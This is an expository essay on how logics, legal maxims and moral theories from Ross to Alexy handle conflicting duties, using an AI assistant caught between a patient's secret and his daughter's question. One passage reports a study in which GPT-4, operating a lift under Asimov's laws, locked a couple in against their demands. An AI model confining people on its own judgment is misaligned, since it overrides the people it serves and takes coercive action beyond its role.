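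The most direct objection to the axiom is that conflicting rules plainly exist. Wright (2022), in a later essay also called *Rightful Machines*, borrows an example from the legal philosophers Pablo Navarro and Jorge Rodríguez. A town passes one law requiring drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbidding them to stop in front of military bases. An agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a military base. Wright argues that anyone who insists that a driver who arrives there has only one real obligation is making a claim about what the law should require, not describing the laws the town has passed.

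### Containing the damage

Other logicians accept that O(a) and O(not a) can both hold, and weaken one of the rules in the derivation instead. *Paraconsistent* logics drop the rule that a contradiction implies everything, but they usually lose some good arguments too. Suppose Smith ought either to fight in the war or to do alternative service, and he ought not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to do alternative service. Wright points out that most paraconsistent deontic logics cannot derive this. They lack the step from "one or the other" and "not the first" to "the second", which was also used to derive that the moon is made of cheese.

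Bas van Fraassen, who believes that genuine dilemmas exist, suggested restricting aggregation so that two obligations combine only if a person could consistently fulfil both. This blocks line 3 of the first derivation, but the explosion returns by another route:

1. O(a), from the promise.
2. O(a or b), from line 1 by inheritance.
3. O(not a), from truthfulness.
4. O((a or b) and not a), from lines 2 and 3 by restricted aggregation. The two are consistent, since the assistant could tell the truth and sell the piano.
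5. O(b), from line 4 by inheritance.

From line 2 onwards, this argument has the same form as the one about Smith. But Smith's duty to fight or serve is a requirement in its own right, whereas "lie or sell the piano" is only a weaker requirement derived from the duty to lie. The formulas do not record where an obligation came from. The logicians van der Torre and Tan report that van Fraassen wondered whether he needed a language in which he could also talk about the imperatives directly.

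Lou Goble, another logician, restricted inheritance so that an obligation to do a passes to whatever a implies only if a is permitted. This stops the second derivation at line 2, because truthfulness makes the lie impermissible, so nothing follows from the duty to lie. Wright tests the repair on a child who has intentionally killed someone, where one statute requires courts to punish killers and another forbids them to punish minors. Goble's rule lets a court conclude that it must punish the child and that it must not, but blocks the further conclusion that it must imprison her, even if punishment always means imprisonment. No absurdity follows, but the court still has no judgment to give. Likewise, the assistant would still have both duties on its list and no reply to give the daughter.

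*Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic* (Goble 2003) replaces the division between ideal worlds and the rest with a ranking from worse to better, in which no world has to be the best. Standard deontic logic is the logic of rankings that are, among other things, *connected*, meaning that at least one of any two worlds is as good as the other. If some worlds can't be ranked this way, obligations can conflict. So anyone who bases the "No Conflicts" axiom on a connected ranking assumes that the world with the lie and the world with the broken promise have a place on a single scale, which Chang denies for options that are on a par.

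### Duties as defaults

Van Fraassen's question about the imperatives suggests a different approach, in which one keeps the norms themselves separate from the duties they produce. John Horty, a philosopher and logician, worked this out with Reiter's default logic. A default rule has three parts: a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion. A person who has established the prerequisite may draw the conclusion as long as nothing else they have established contradicts the justification. The patient's case needs two such rules, and a third is useful for comparison:

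- *Truthfulness:* if someone asks a question, and nothing established rules out an honest answer, answer honestly.
- *Promise:* if there is a promise to keep a secret, and nothing established rules out keeping it, keep it.
- *Kindness:* if someone is worried, and nothing established rules out speaking gently, speak gently.

If the assistant applies the truthfulness rule first, it concludes that it should answer honestly. That rules out keeping the secret, so it can no longer apply the promise rule. If it applies the promise rule first, it concludes that it should say no, which blocks the truthfulness rule. It can apply the kindness rule either way. A set of conclusions to which no further rule applies is called an *extension*. This case has two extensions, one in which the assistant gently tells the truth and one in which it gently lies.

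Neither extension mentions the piano, so the explosion is gone, but the assistant still has to choose between them. On van Fraassen's approach, an act is obligatory if at least one extension requires it, so lying and telling the truth are both obligatory again. One could more cautiously count an act as obligatory only if every extension requires it. The assistant would then have to be gentle, but would have no duty to lie or to tell the truth.

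To get a single answer, somebody has to say which rule to apply first. Horty later added an explicit ordering of the defaults. If the promise comes before truthfulness, only the extension with the lie survives, and reversing the order leaves only the one with the truth. The logic works with either ordering and gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Default reasoning is *non-monotonic*, meaning that new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. If the father says that he no longer minds his daughter knowing, the promise rule loses its prerequisite, and the assistant withdraws the conclusion that it should lie. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) notes that adding a new norm can have the same effect. In ordinary logic, by contrast, whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more.

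### Wright's two demands on a logic

Wright argues that a logic of legal duties should allow people to describe a conflict but require them to resolve it. The town really has passed both of its traffic laws, so a logic that cannot represent both gets the facts wrong. But the conflict has to be resolved, because nobody could reasonably agree to live under rules that made them liable to punishment whatever they did. Standard deontic logic cannot represent the conflict. Goble's logic and the paraconsistent ones can, but they don't require anyone to resolve it, since they isolate the contradiction and leave it in place. Wright argues separately that only a public authority is entitled to resolve the conflict.

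Defaults come closer to meeting both demands. Wright demonstrates this with *answer set programming*, in which a programmer writes rules that apply unless the program can prove an exception, and the program lists every stable, consistent set of conclusions. In the main example, someone shoots an attacker. One rule permits killing in self-defence, another forbids killing that meets the definition of murder, and the shooting fits both. Wright then changed the program in stages and ran it after each change:

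| Stage | Sets of conclusions |
|---|---|
| Both rules, each open to exceptions | 3 |
| A line added that requires at least one ruling | 2 |
| Self-defence written into the murder rule as an exception | 1 |
| New facts: the killer did not retreat, but was insane. New rule: insanity excuses killing | 2 |
| Insanity written into the murder rule as a second exception | 1 |

Of the three sets at the first stage, one permits the shooting, one forbids it, and one gives no ruling. The patient's case has the same pattern if truthfulness and the promise are written in Wright's format. In one set the assistant must tell the truth, in another it must lie, and in the third neither principle applies. Requiring a ruling removes the third set. The program also lists the exceptions behind each result, so a reader can see which rule was overridden.

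The example also shows how much is decided outside the logic. The program goes from two sets to one only when Wright rewrites a rule, following the common law on self-defence. Wright also chose to add the line of code that requires a ruling. The reason for that requirement concerns coercion, which doesn't apply to the assistant, because no court is going to punish it for either answer. The assistant has to resolve its conflict only because the daughter is waiting for a reply.

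Programs of this kind can also steer a machine that learns. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used a theorem prover to check the moves of an agent learning to play Pac-Man under added rules of "benevolence". The agent learned to pursue both its original goal and compliance, and it received a punishment when it broke a rule. These punishments changed its behaviour effectively whatever their size. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt such a supervisor with answer set programming and compared the two versions on games, including one in which Pac-Man may not eat ghosts. Both systems enforce norms that a programmer has already encoded, and any priorities the programmer has given them.

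Wright considers one alternative to defaults, the theory of *belief revision* that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It describes how to add a statement to a body of beliefs, how to remove one, and how to add one while giving up whatever contradicts it. Applying it to norms means changing the rules themselves, so the assistant would have to narrow either "do not lie" or "keep your promises" until the two no longer clashed. Wright leans towards this approach for law because every change appears in the text of the rules, whereas a system of defaults may keep two rules that seem to conflict and store their ranking elsewhere. The two approaches are formally equivalent once one adds a further operation that Alchourrón devised, so the choice affects how easy the rules are to read more than what they require. Revision also needs a ranking, because the general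 theory does not determine which principle to narrow.

### Strict priority orders

A programmer can introduce a ranking without presenting it as one. Wright describes a program by the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia about Kant's murderer at the door. One line of the program made lying worse than any other act except murder. When Ganascia deleted the exception for murder, the program produced some sets of conclusions in which lying was unjust and others in which murder was. Wright objects that such results only reflect moral choices Ganascia made while writing the code.

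A *strict priority order* makes the choice explicit by giving each principle a fixed rank, and the higher principle prevails in every conflict. If truthfulness ranks first, the assistant tells the daughter the truth, and if promises rank first, it lies. Anyone can predict the result and check it. But the order ignores how much each principle matters in a particular case. With truthfulness first, the assistant would have to reveal the father's secret even if a trivial lie about where it had spent the afternoon would protect him. With promises first, it would have to go on lying even if his illness were hereditary and his daughter were about to have a child.

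A strict order also gives no answer when both sides of a conflict have the same rank. Wright's ranking puts duties that the law can enforce above ethical duties that it cannot. Under this ranking, a bystander must not push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, because the man has a legal right not to be killed and the duty to rescue the five is ethical. But the driver of a runaway trolley who can only steer towards five people or towards one has a legal duty not to kill the five and a legal duty not to kill the one, so the ranking cannot decide between them.

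Wright reads Kant's essay on lying in the same way, as a claim that a legal duty to testify truthfully takes priority over any ethical duty to prevent harm. The daughter is not taking testimony, and a private promise of secrecy is not necessarily a contract, so the assistant may have two ethical duties and no legal one. If a law on medical confidentiality covered the assistant, Wright's ranking would favour the father.

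The most famous strict ranking of rules is fictional. In 1942 Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave these laws to GPT-4, a 2023 language model that newer models have since replaced. They told it that it was operating a lift in a city under lockdown because of a deadly virus, where everyone had orders to stay where they were. In the scenario, a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown entered the lift and insisted on going to the lobby.

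GPT-4 decided to lock the couple in to keep them safe. When the researchers later told it that some time had passed, it released them, on the ground that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good. According to He and colleagues, this was a utilitarian assessment in which the model weighed its obligations against each other.

The ranking did put the couple's safety above their order to go to the lobby, which came under the Second Law. But infection and imprisonment are both harms under the First Law. Locking the doors risks injuring the couple through action, and opening them risks allowing harm through inaction. The laws do not rank either half of the First Law above the other, so the model had to compare the harms itself, and its answer changed as time passed. This single conversation does not show how often GPT-4 would have acted this way, but the gap in the laws does not depend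 on the model. The patient's case has a similar gap, because the father's instruction to keep the secret and the daughter's demand for an answer are both human orders under the Second Law, and the father and daughter might each also be harmed.

### Higher, later, more specific

Lawyers cannot rank every pair of rules in advance, because legislatures keep making new ones. Instead, they use three maxims to decide which rule applies, based on features other than the rules' content. The higher law prevails over the lower (*lex superior*), the later over the earlier (*lex posterior*), and the more specific over the more general (*lex specialis*). He et al. illustrate the first with the United States Constitution, under which federal law takes precedence over conflicting state law.

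Each maxim is a second-order norm, meaning a norm about other norms. According to *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), the input/output logics, an established family, can derive a definite duty from a conditional norm and handle some conflicts, but they cannot express second-order norms. The paper offers a simple system that can, with obligations that govern when other obligations apply.

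Only the maxim about dates settles the case of the stop sign in front of the military base. The same town passed both laws, so neither is higher. Neither is more specific, because most stop signs are not near bases and most places in front of bases have no stop sign. If the town passed the law on bases second, drivers must keep going, and if it passed the law on stop signs second, they must stop, although nobody had this junction in mind when passing either law. He and colleagues describe one more option for American courts. When a legislature adopts two truly contradictory provisions at the same time, a court gives effect to neither, so the driver could either stop or keep going.

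The maxims fit the patient's case even less well. No legislature issued the two principles, so neither is higher, unless perhaps the assistant's employer has a written rule against lying to families. The principles also overlap as the traffic laws do, since most lies protect no secret and most secrets can be kept without lying, so neither is a special case of the other. The promise to the father is more recent than the general duty to be truthful, so the maxim about later law might favour the lie. But in the earlier variation, where the assistant had also promised the daughter a year before to tell her if her father fell ill, the same maxim would let the assistant cancel that promise by making a contrary one to somebody else. Unlike a legislature, which can repeal its own statutes, a person who makes a promise gives up the power to cancel it unilaterally.

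Two of the maxims can also conflict with each other. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) studies the instructions that one person gives over time. Suppose your sister says "Do not help me cook" and later "Help me cook these vegetables." The second instruction is later and more specific, so you should help with the vegetables but not with the rest of the cooking. If she gives the same instructions in the opposite order, the later one is more general. In the paper's system, the general prohibition then defeats the specific request entirely, and you should not help even with the vegetables.

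That is probably what the sister means, but lawyers often reach the opposite result, using a further maxim that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. If an old rule lets ambulances park at the hospital door and the city council later bans parking on that street, most people would assume the council forgot about ambulances. Whether the later rule or the narrower one should win therefore depends on whether the rule-maker changed their mind or overlooked an exception, and we can't tell which from either maxim.

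Olson and colleagues also argue that people sometimes credit specificity with resolving a conflict that never existed. If the sister says that you must cook on Monday and that helping her cook is optional, the second statement seems to make an exception to the first. But you can fulfil a duty to cook in many ways, so the duty doesn't require you to help her in particular. A prohibition on helping her cook, by contrast, rules out every way of helping her.

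Even when one rule really is more specific than another, Wright objects to letting it win automatically. Suppose that killers should be punished, that all soldiers are killers, and that soldiers should not be punished. The rule about soldiers is more specific, so it would protect every soldier, including one whose killings were war crimes. Wright therefore wants courts and legislatures, not programmers, to decide when the more specific rule should win.

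*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes SocialBot, a working program that builds on ideas close to those of Olson and colleagues. By default, a later statement can add an exception to an earlier norm without the program having to edit or delete that norm. The researchers wrote test dialogues covering every type of conflict they had defined, fed them to SocialBot one sentence at a time, and compared its answer to a question about each dialogue with the correct label. They conclude that it accurately tracked what its users currently wanted and obeyed those wishes when it planned. This is good evidence that a machine can follow a person who changes their mind. But the assistant faces two people who want different things, and a rule about the order in which one person speaks can't settle whose wishes it should follow.

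### Rewriting a principle

A norm can be ranked below another without being discarded. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) allows an agent to keep, remove or modify a norm. For example, Andy must go to work each weekday, but if he requests a day off, his permission to take it overrides that duty, which still holds for the rest of the year.

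The philosopher Henry Richardson gave the best-known account of this idea in 1990 and called it *specification*. Specifying a norm means adding clauses about who must act, when, how, towards whom or for what purpose, until it no longer conflicts with the other norm. The result has to be recognisable as a version of the original, and whoever specifies it should be able to explain how it fits with the rest of what they believe. If "Keep your promises" becomes "keep promises of secrecy by every means short of a lie", the assistant tells the daughter. If "Do not lie" becomes "do not lie, except to protect what a patient has told you in confidence about his own illness", the assistant says no.

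Specification has two advantages over a strict priority order. It settles one kind of conflict without committing the assistant to putting promises above truthfulness, or the reverse, everywhere else. It also requires a justification for the new clause, which a bare ranking does not. The first clause could rest on Donagan's argument that people should not be able to cancel what they owe to others by making a promise. The second could rest on the idea that the facts about a person's body are theirs to disclose. Each clause fits well with many other beliefs, so fit alone may not be enough to choose between them.

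Specified rules also tend to accumulate exceptions. In Wright's program, two cases added two exceptions to the rule against murder, and a real criminal code would need many more. If the assistant adopts the exception for patients' confidences, it will soon meet the daughter whose father's illness is hereditary, and will need an exception to the exception. Suppose the right answer could depend on whether the illness is hereditary, whether the daughter has a decision to make soon, and whether the father is likely to tell her himself. A rule covering every combination would have to address eight kinds of case, and with ten such features it would have to address 1,024. Nobody would write such a rule in advance, so the assistant would sooner or later meet a combination its principles did not cover.

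## Weighing principles case by case

Someone who weighs principles can keep "do not lie" and "keep your promises" short, without needing a rule with 1,024 clauses. They accept that either principle may give way, and compare how much each one matters in each case. The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of this method. Lawyers have since tried to express it as arithmetic, and two researchers have built it into software.

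### Ross's list of duties

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, starts from cases that most people find easy. If someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, they should obviously break the appointment. Ross reads Kant's strict duties as forbidding this. The philosopher G. E. Moore could explain it by saying that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, but Ross thinks that this gets ordinary moral thinking wrong. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Moore's view requires breaking the promise. Ross expects most people to disagree, and to want a much larger gain before they broke their word.

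So the promise has its own weight, but a large enough good can outweigh it. Ross calls keeping the promise a *prima facie duty*, a duty that holds unless a weightier one opposes it. He apologises for the phrase, because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He means a real feature of the situation, which remains even when another duty outweighs it.

His first list has seven kinds of duty:

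- *fidelity*, to keep promises, including implicit ones
- *reparation*, to make up for wrongs one has done
- *gratitude*, to return services
- *justice*, to bring people's happiness into line with what they deserve
- *beneficence*, to make others better off
- *self-improvement*, to become wiser or more virtuous
- *non-maleficence*, to avoid injuring others

Ross later includes justice and self-improvement under a general duty to produce good, which leaves five duties. He does not claim that the list is complete.

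Ross's list does not include truthfulness as a separate duty. He thinks that people who enter a conversation implicitly promise not to lie, so he puts the duty under fidelity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he also counted a lie as an injury to the person who hears it. The entry expresses doubt that these two sources are enough, since a lie that harms nobody may still bypass the hearer's will in an objectionable way.

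If Ross is right about lying, the assistant in the patient's case has made two promises, an explicit one to the father and an implicit one to the daughter. Ross later held that explicit promises bind more than casual ones, which favours the father. He also held that recent promises bind more than old ones, which favours the daughter, because the implicit promise to her arose only in this evening's conversation. The lie would also injure her, and Ross regards the duty not to injure as especially binding. But the truth might injure the father, if he is right to dread what will follow. Ross's list of duties helps the assistant notice these considerations but does not determine which of them outweigh the others.

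Ross holds that the general duties are self-evident to a mature person, much as the axioms of arithmetic are. He thinks a judgement about what to do in a particular case is not self-evident, because the act is right in some respects and wrong in others. The judgement also does not follow logically from the general duties, because no further principle states how to combine them. He compares duties to the forces on a moving body, each of which contributes to the result. This makes his theory seem more precise than it is, since physicists have a rule for adding forces. His comparison with a poem is closer, because nobody deduces how good a poem is from a list of its particular beauties and faults.

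Ross says that duties to keep promises, repair wrongs and return services are generally stringent. For anything beyond that, he quotes Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception." The assistant should study the situation as fully as it can and then judge which duty is more pressing. Ross calls this judgement highly fallible but says there is no other guide.

### Rawls's complaint

The American political philosopher John Rawls objected to such a theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He wrote that if nobody can say how to weigh several principles against one another, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". He called a view of justice with that gap "but half a conception". Rawls put his own two principles in strict order, so that basic rights come before the fair distribution of wealth and opportunity.

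Ross had already answered an earlier version of the complaint by pointing out that his opponents faced the same problem. Moore believed that knowledge and pleasure are both good, but anyone who has to choose between producing one and producing the other must rely on an opinion about which is greater. Ross also saw no reason why every right act should be right for the same reason, and he thought it mattered more for a theory to fit people's convictions than to be tidy.

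The reply to Moore does not apply to Rawls, who had ranked his principles, but a ranking that completes a theory may do so by giving bad answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Ross could object that a strict order forbids even a trivial violation of somebody's rights, however much it would help the worst off, which many people find hard to accept. Similarly, an assistant that always put truthfulness first would have to refuse to tell a trivial lie, however much it would help someone.

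Rawls still has a point that discussion can come to an end. Suppose the day nurse and the night nurse agree about every fact, including how frightened the father is and what the daughter would do if she knew. The day nurse judges that truthfulness weighs more here, and the night nurse judges that the promise does. Ross allows them to test these judgements against their other convictions. The night nurse might ask whether her colleague would also refuse to lie to protect a surprise party. But if they still disagree after this kind of testing, they have nothing left to appeal to. A developer would have a further problem, because nobody could check the results of the instruction "perceive which duty is weightier".

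### Why a principle can lose and survive

In the 1960s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the idea of weight to separate two kinds of legal norm. A *rule*, in his sense, either applies or does not. If the law requires three witnesses for a valid will, a will with two is invalid. If two rules give opposite results, at least one must be invalid or contain an exception. A *principle* is a consideration that supports a decision without requiring it, and unlike a rule, it has weight.

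Dworkin's best-known example is the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In 1889 a New York court relied on it to stop a young man from inheriting under the will of the grandfather he had murdered. Yet the law also lets people profit from wrongs. Someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough may acquire a right to cross it. Dworkin thought that other considerations outweigh the principle in such cases, so they neither refute it nor call for a list of exceptions.

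The same goes for the patient's case. If the assistant's employer forbids staff to disclose a diagnosis without written consent, that is a rule, and the assistant only has to check for a signature. "Do not lie" and "keep your promises" are principles. Whichever one is outweighed this evening will still apply tomorrow, and the assistant will not have to rewrite it, as Richardson's method of specification would require.

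H. L. A. Hart replied that rules and principles differ only in degree. The New York statute on wills was a rule, yet a principle outweighed it in the murderer's case, and it remained valid for other wills. Hart seems right about that case, but if rules are weighed too, it becomes more important to know how weighing works.

### Alexy's weight formula

Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, gave the most explicit answer. He was trying to reconstruct how constitutional courts, above all Germany's, decide between rights that collide. He describes principles as norms that people should fulfil as far as the facts and other norms allow. When fulfilling one means sacrificing another, the importance of the gain must match the size of the sacrifice. For the promise (p) and truthfulness (t), his formula is:

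Wₚₜ = (Iₚ × Aₚ × Rₚ) / (Iₜ × Aₜ × Rₜ)

*I* is the *intensity* of the interference with a principle if the other one wins, so Iₚ measures how much telling the truth would interfere with the promise. *A* is the *abstract weight* of the principle, its importance apart from the case. *R* is the *reliability* of the assumptions behind the estimate. If the quotient is above 1, the promise prevails. If it is below 1, truthfulness prevails, and at exactly 1 they tie.

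Alexy rates each quantity on a three-point scale. A light interference scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4, and abstract weights use the same numbers. Reliability is 1 for assumptions that are certain or well supported, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for those that are merely not evidently false.

One of Alexy's examples concerns a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay damages, and the magazine took the case to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. On Alexy's reading, the damages seriously interfered with free expression (4), while "born murderer", in a satirical context, interfered at most moderately with the officer's rights (2). Free expression therefore outweighed the officer's rights by 4/2, and the magazine did not have to pay for that insult. "Cripple" interfered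 seriously with his rights (4), so the two sides were tied and the award for that insult stood.

In the patient's case, suppose that the two principles have equal abstract weight, so that *A* cancels out. Telling the daughter would seriously interfere with the promise, because the father would lose control over who knows about his illness and would spend his last months with the consequences he fears. Lying would seriously interfere with truthfulness, because the daughter would plan those months based on a false belief. If all the assumptions are reliable, the result is 4/4 = 1, a tie.

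Now suppose that the assistant has only the father's word that disclosure would harm him. That assumption is plausible and no more, so Rₚ falls to ½. The quotient becomes (4 × ½) / (4 × 1) = ½, and the assistant should tell the truth. Other assumptions give other results:

| What the assistant assumes | Promise | Truthfulness | Quotient | Which prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both interferences are serious, on reliable evidence | 4 | 4 | 1 | Neither |
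| The harm of disclosure is only plausible | 2 | 4 | ½ | Truthfulness |
| The harm of the lie is only plausible too | 2 | 2 | 1 | Neither |
| Both harms are certain, but the father will tell her next week, so the lie is a moderate interference | 4 | 2 | 2 | Promise |

The nurses can accept the formula and still disagree about what to put into it. It may still help them if they find that they differ only about whether disclosure would harm the father, because they can ask his doctor. But if they differ about whether lying to a daughter is a serious or a moderate interference, the formula only restates their original dispute in numbers.

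They may even disagree about what they are rating. Rₚ fell to ½ because the harm to the father was uncertain. But telling the daughter would certainly break the assistant's promise, whether or not any harm followed. Ross, who thought that a promise binds apart from its consequences, would presumably leave Rₚ at 1, and the case would again be a tie.

The choice of numbers for the scale can also change the result. Suppose the harm of disclosure is serious but only plausible, and the lie would certainly interfere with truthfulness to a moderate degree. On Alexy's scale of 1, 2 and 4, the promise scores 4 × ½ = 2 and truthfulness scores 2, so they tie. On a scale of 1, 2 and 3, the promise scores 1½ against 2, so truthfulness outweighs it. On a scale of 1, 3 and 9, the promise scores 4½ against 3, so the promise outweighs truthfulness. Alexy doubles the value at each step because a principle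 resists more and more strongly as the interference with it grows. That is a reason for the steps to widen, but tripling the value would satisfy it equally well.

A tie is also easier for a constitutional court to handle than for the assistant. The court in the magazine's case was reviewing a decision that someone else had already made, and could let it stand. In general, Alexy treats a tie as leaving the legislature free to choose. The assistant has no earlier decision to leave in place, so after a tie it still has to decide what to do.

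Some considerations should perhaps be filtered out before anyone scores and multiplies them. Owens argues that an obligation not only counts in favour of an act but also excludes certain reasons against it from consideration. A conscientious person who has promised to go on holiday with a friend does not compare the trip with a more attractive invitation that arrives later. Similarly, a lie would spare the assistant an awkward hour with the daughter, but an assistant that rated this as a light benefit and gave it a score of 1 would have misunderstood what it owes her.

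### Learning the balance from examples

One could collect cases in which the right answer is clear and look for a pattern, instead of choosing the numbers on a scale. In the mid-2000s Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, did this for one medical dilemma. They adopted Ross's approach but thought its main defect was that it had no decision procedure. To supply one, they turned to an early paper by Rawls, who had proposed deriving principles from considered judgements about cases and then testing them on further cases.

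In the dilemma, a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. The program treats each case in four steps:

1. Each of the two actions receives a score for each duty, from −2 for the worst violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.
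2. The program subtracts the scores of one action from those of the other, duty by duty.
3. It compares the three differences with a learned principle, which consists of minimum values that the differences must reach.
4. If the differences meet one of the principle's sets of conditions, the first action is preferable.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because he wrongly believes that all medicines are poisonous. Someone might score trying again to persuade him at −1 for autonomy, +2 for avoiding harm and +2 for doing good, and accepting his refusal at +1, −2 and −2. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives −2, +4 and +4, so trying again is worse for autonomy and much better for the other two duties. The principle has to determine whether those gains outweigh the loss of autonomy.

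The Andersons found the principle using *inductive logic programming*, a method that learns logical rules from examples. The program began with the most general hypothesis, that every action is preferable to every other, which covers all the correct examples but also all the incorrect ones. It then added and tightened conditions until the hypothesis covered all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones.

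The dilemma has only 18 possible cases under this scoring. The Andersons gave the program four of them with the right answers, and made four incorrect examples by swapping the two actions. The learned principle gave the accepted answer in the other 14. It says that a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. The patient who fears all medicines meets both conditions, so the worker should try again.

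The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before, and they took it as evidence that machine learning could advance ethics. The principle is sensible and easier to check than many learned systems. But there were only 18 cases, and the accepted answers came from the discussion of similar cases in a single book, by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The Andersons assumed that other ethicists would agree with it. The 14 successes therefore show that the principle extends one view of refusals consistently, but they are weak evidence about whether that view is right.

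Two prototype programs used the result. MedEthEx converted a user's answers about a case into scores and gave a recommendation with its justification. EthEl was designed to remind elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor would enter when a dose was due, how much harm could follow from missing it, how much good it would do, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur or the good to be lost. As time passed, the program raised the scores for reminding the patient. If the patient ignored the reminders, it raised the scores for notifying the doctor, until the principle favoured doing so.

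EthEl faced a loosely similar problem to the assistant's, since it had to decide when to report something that a patient might prefer to keep private. But its principle could not determine what to tell the daughter, because all three duties were owed to the patient and no score recorded whether anyone else had been told the truth. A programmer could add a fourth duty, but would then need a new set of cases about lying to relatives, with answers that ethicists agree on.

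The principle does apply to a conversation the assistant could have had with the father earlier in the day. If he wanted secrecy because of an irrational fear, his decision was not fully autonomous, and the risk of harm might have justified urging him to reconsider. If he had agreed, the daughter's question would have caused no conflict.

### Values without a common scale

In 1988 Antonin Scalia, a justice of the United States Supreme Court, compared weighing the interests in one case to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". He objected that the interests on the two sides were *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit measures both. Honesty towards a daughter and loyalty to her father may be incommensurable too.

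People can sometimes compare things without a common unit. Anyone can see that saving a friend's life matters more than arriving on time, though no unit measures both friendship and punctuality. Alexy makes a related reply, that judges compare how serious the interference with free expression or with a person's dignity is from the standpoint of the constitution, which both sides accept, rather than comparing the two values directly. That is a reasonable answer for a court, but the assistant has no such shared standpoint, because the nurses disagree about how morally serious a lie is.

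Chang's idea that two options can be on a par causes a subtler difficulty. Alexy's formula can only score such options as equal, and if they were equal, any improvement to one of them should break the tie. The formula's coarse scale partly hides this difference. A lie that also spares the daughter a sleepless night is still a serious interference with truthfulness, so the score stays at 4/4. But if the assistant keeps adding small improvements, somebody will eventually reclassify the interference as moderate, and the verdict will jump from a tie to 4/2. Alexy also proposed a finer scale with nine steps, which makes the jumps smaller and more frequent. But it requires people to distinguish, for example, the upper end of "moderate" from the lower end of "serious", which they may be unable to do reliably.

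The Andersons' method handles incommensurable values better. Their program subtracts autonomy scores only from autonomy scores, and harm scores only from harm scores. It never adds the three differences, so it does not have to assume that one unit of autonomy is worth one unit of harm. It learns which patterns of gain and loss people accept.

It therefore depends on people who accept the same patterns. The Andersons used only cases with an agreed answer, and chose medical ethics partly because experts there agree more often than elsewhere. They acknowledged that a machine's ethics cannot be more complete than accepted ethical theory, and hoped that machines would rarely have to act on disputed questions. The patient's case raises a disputed question, since Kant forbids the lie and Ross thinks that lying is sometimes right. The program would learn one principle from the day nurse's answers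 and another from the night nurse's. Pooling their answers would give it contradictory examples, which no consistent principle could fit. Treating the majority's answer as correct would make the examples consistent, but the machine would then be following a vote.

Experts can disagree even when the values are commensurable. One nurse may have thought harder than another, or have seen more families find out too late. But a program that receives only their verdicts cannot distinguish a mistake from a conflict that has no single answer, so it must learn from both in the same way.

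### What the losing duty leaves behind

Bernard Williams argued that when two duties conflict, the one that is overridden still matters afterwards. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek legend sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Williams thought that even a man who was sure he had acted for the best could lie awake afterwards, and that his regret would not be irrational, because the duty he overrode had not turned out to be a mistake.

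Regret is weak evidence for this, because people also regret harms they were not to blame for. Williams himself described a lorry driver who accidentally runs over a child and feels worse than any bystander, though he has broken no duty. A sceptic could add that people brought up to hate lying will feel bad after any lie, even one they were right to tell.

Owens meets this objection by separating regret from guilt. Someone who must distribute a scarce drug among strangers and cannot save them all may feel awful about those who die, and may hope for the survivors' understanding, but they have wronged nobody and need no forgiveness. If that person had promised the drug to one group before discovering that it could save more people elsewhere, they should still save the larger number, but they would have a reason to ask the first group's forgiveness. Owens thinks that they would feel differently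 if a flood had swept the drug away. The flood would have made the promise impossible to keep, whereas the duty to save more lives only justified breaking it.

Owens also gives a less dramatic case that resembles the assistant's. A member of a philosophy department has promised its chair, who is worried about morale, not to tell colleagues that they have little chance of getting a new post. The colleagues ought to know this, but Owens thinks that such a promise can still bind, and that someone who justifiably broke it would not be to blame but would still need to ask for forgiveness.

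Ross writes that someone who rightly breaks a promise feels something milder, compunction rather than shame or repentance, and has a duty to make it up to the other person somehow. His list of duties does not quite explain this one, because reparation rests on an earlier wrongful act, and on his own account breaking the promise was right. Owens can explain the duty more easily, since he thinks a justified act can still wrong the person who was promised.

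We can give a machine the duty to make amends without deciding whether it can feel compunction. In the Andersons' scoring, the chosen action may have negative scores, but the program uses them only to make the choice. A system could instead treat each negative score as a task to complete afterwards. If the assistant tells the daughter the truth, it should promptly tell the father that it did so and why, apologise, and offer to help them talk. If it lies, it should press the father to release it from the promise or speak to the daughter himself, tell no more lies, and correct the first one as soon as he agrees.

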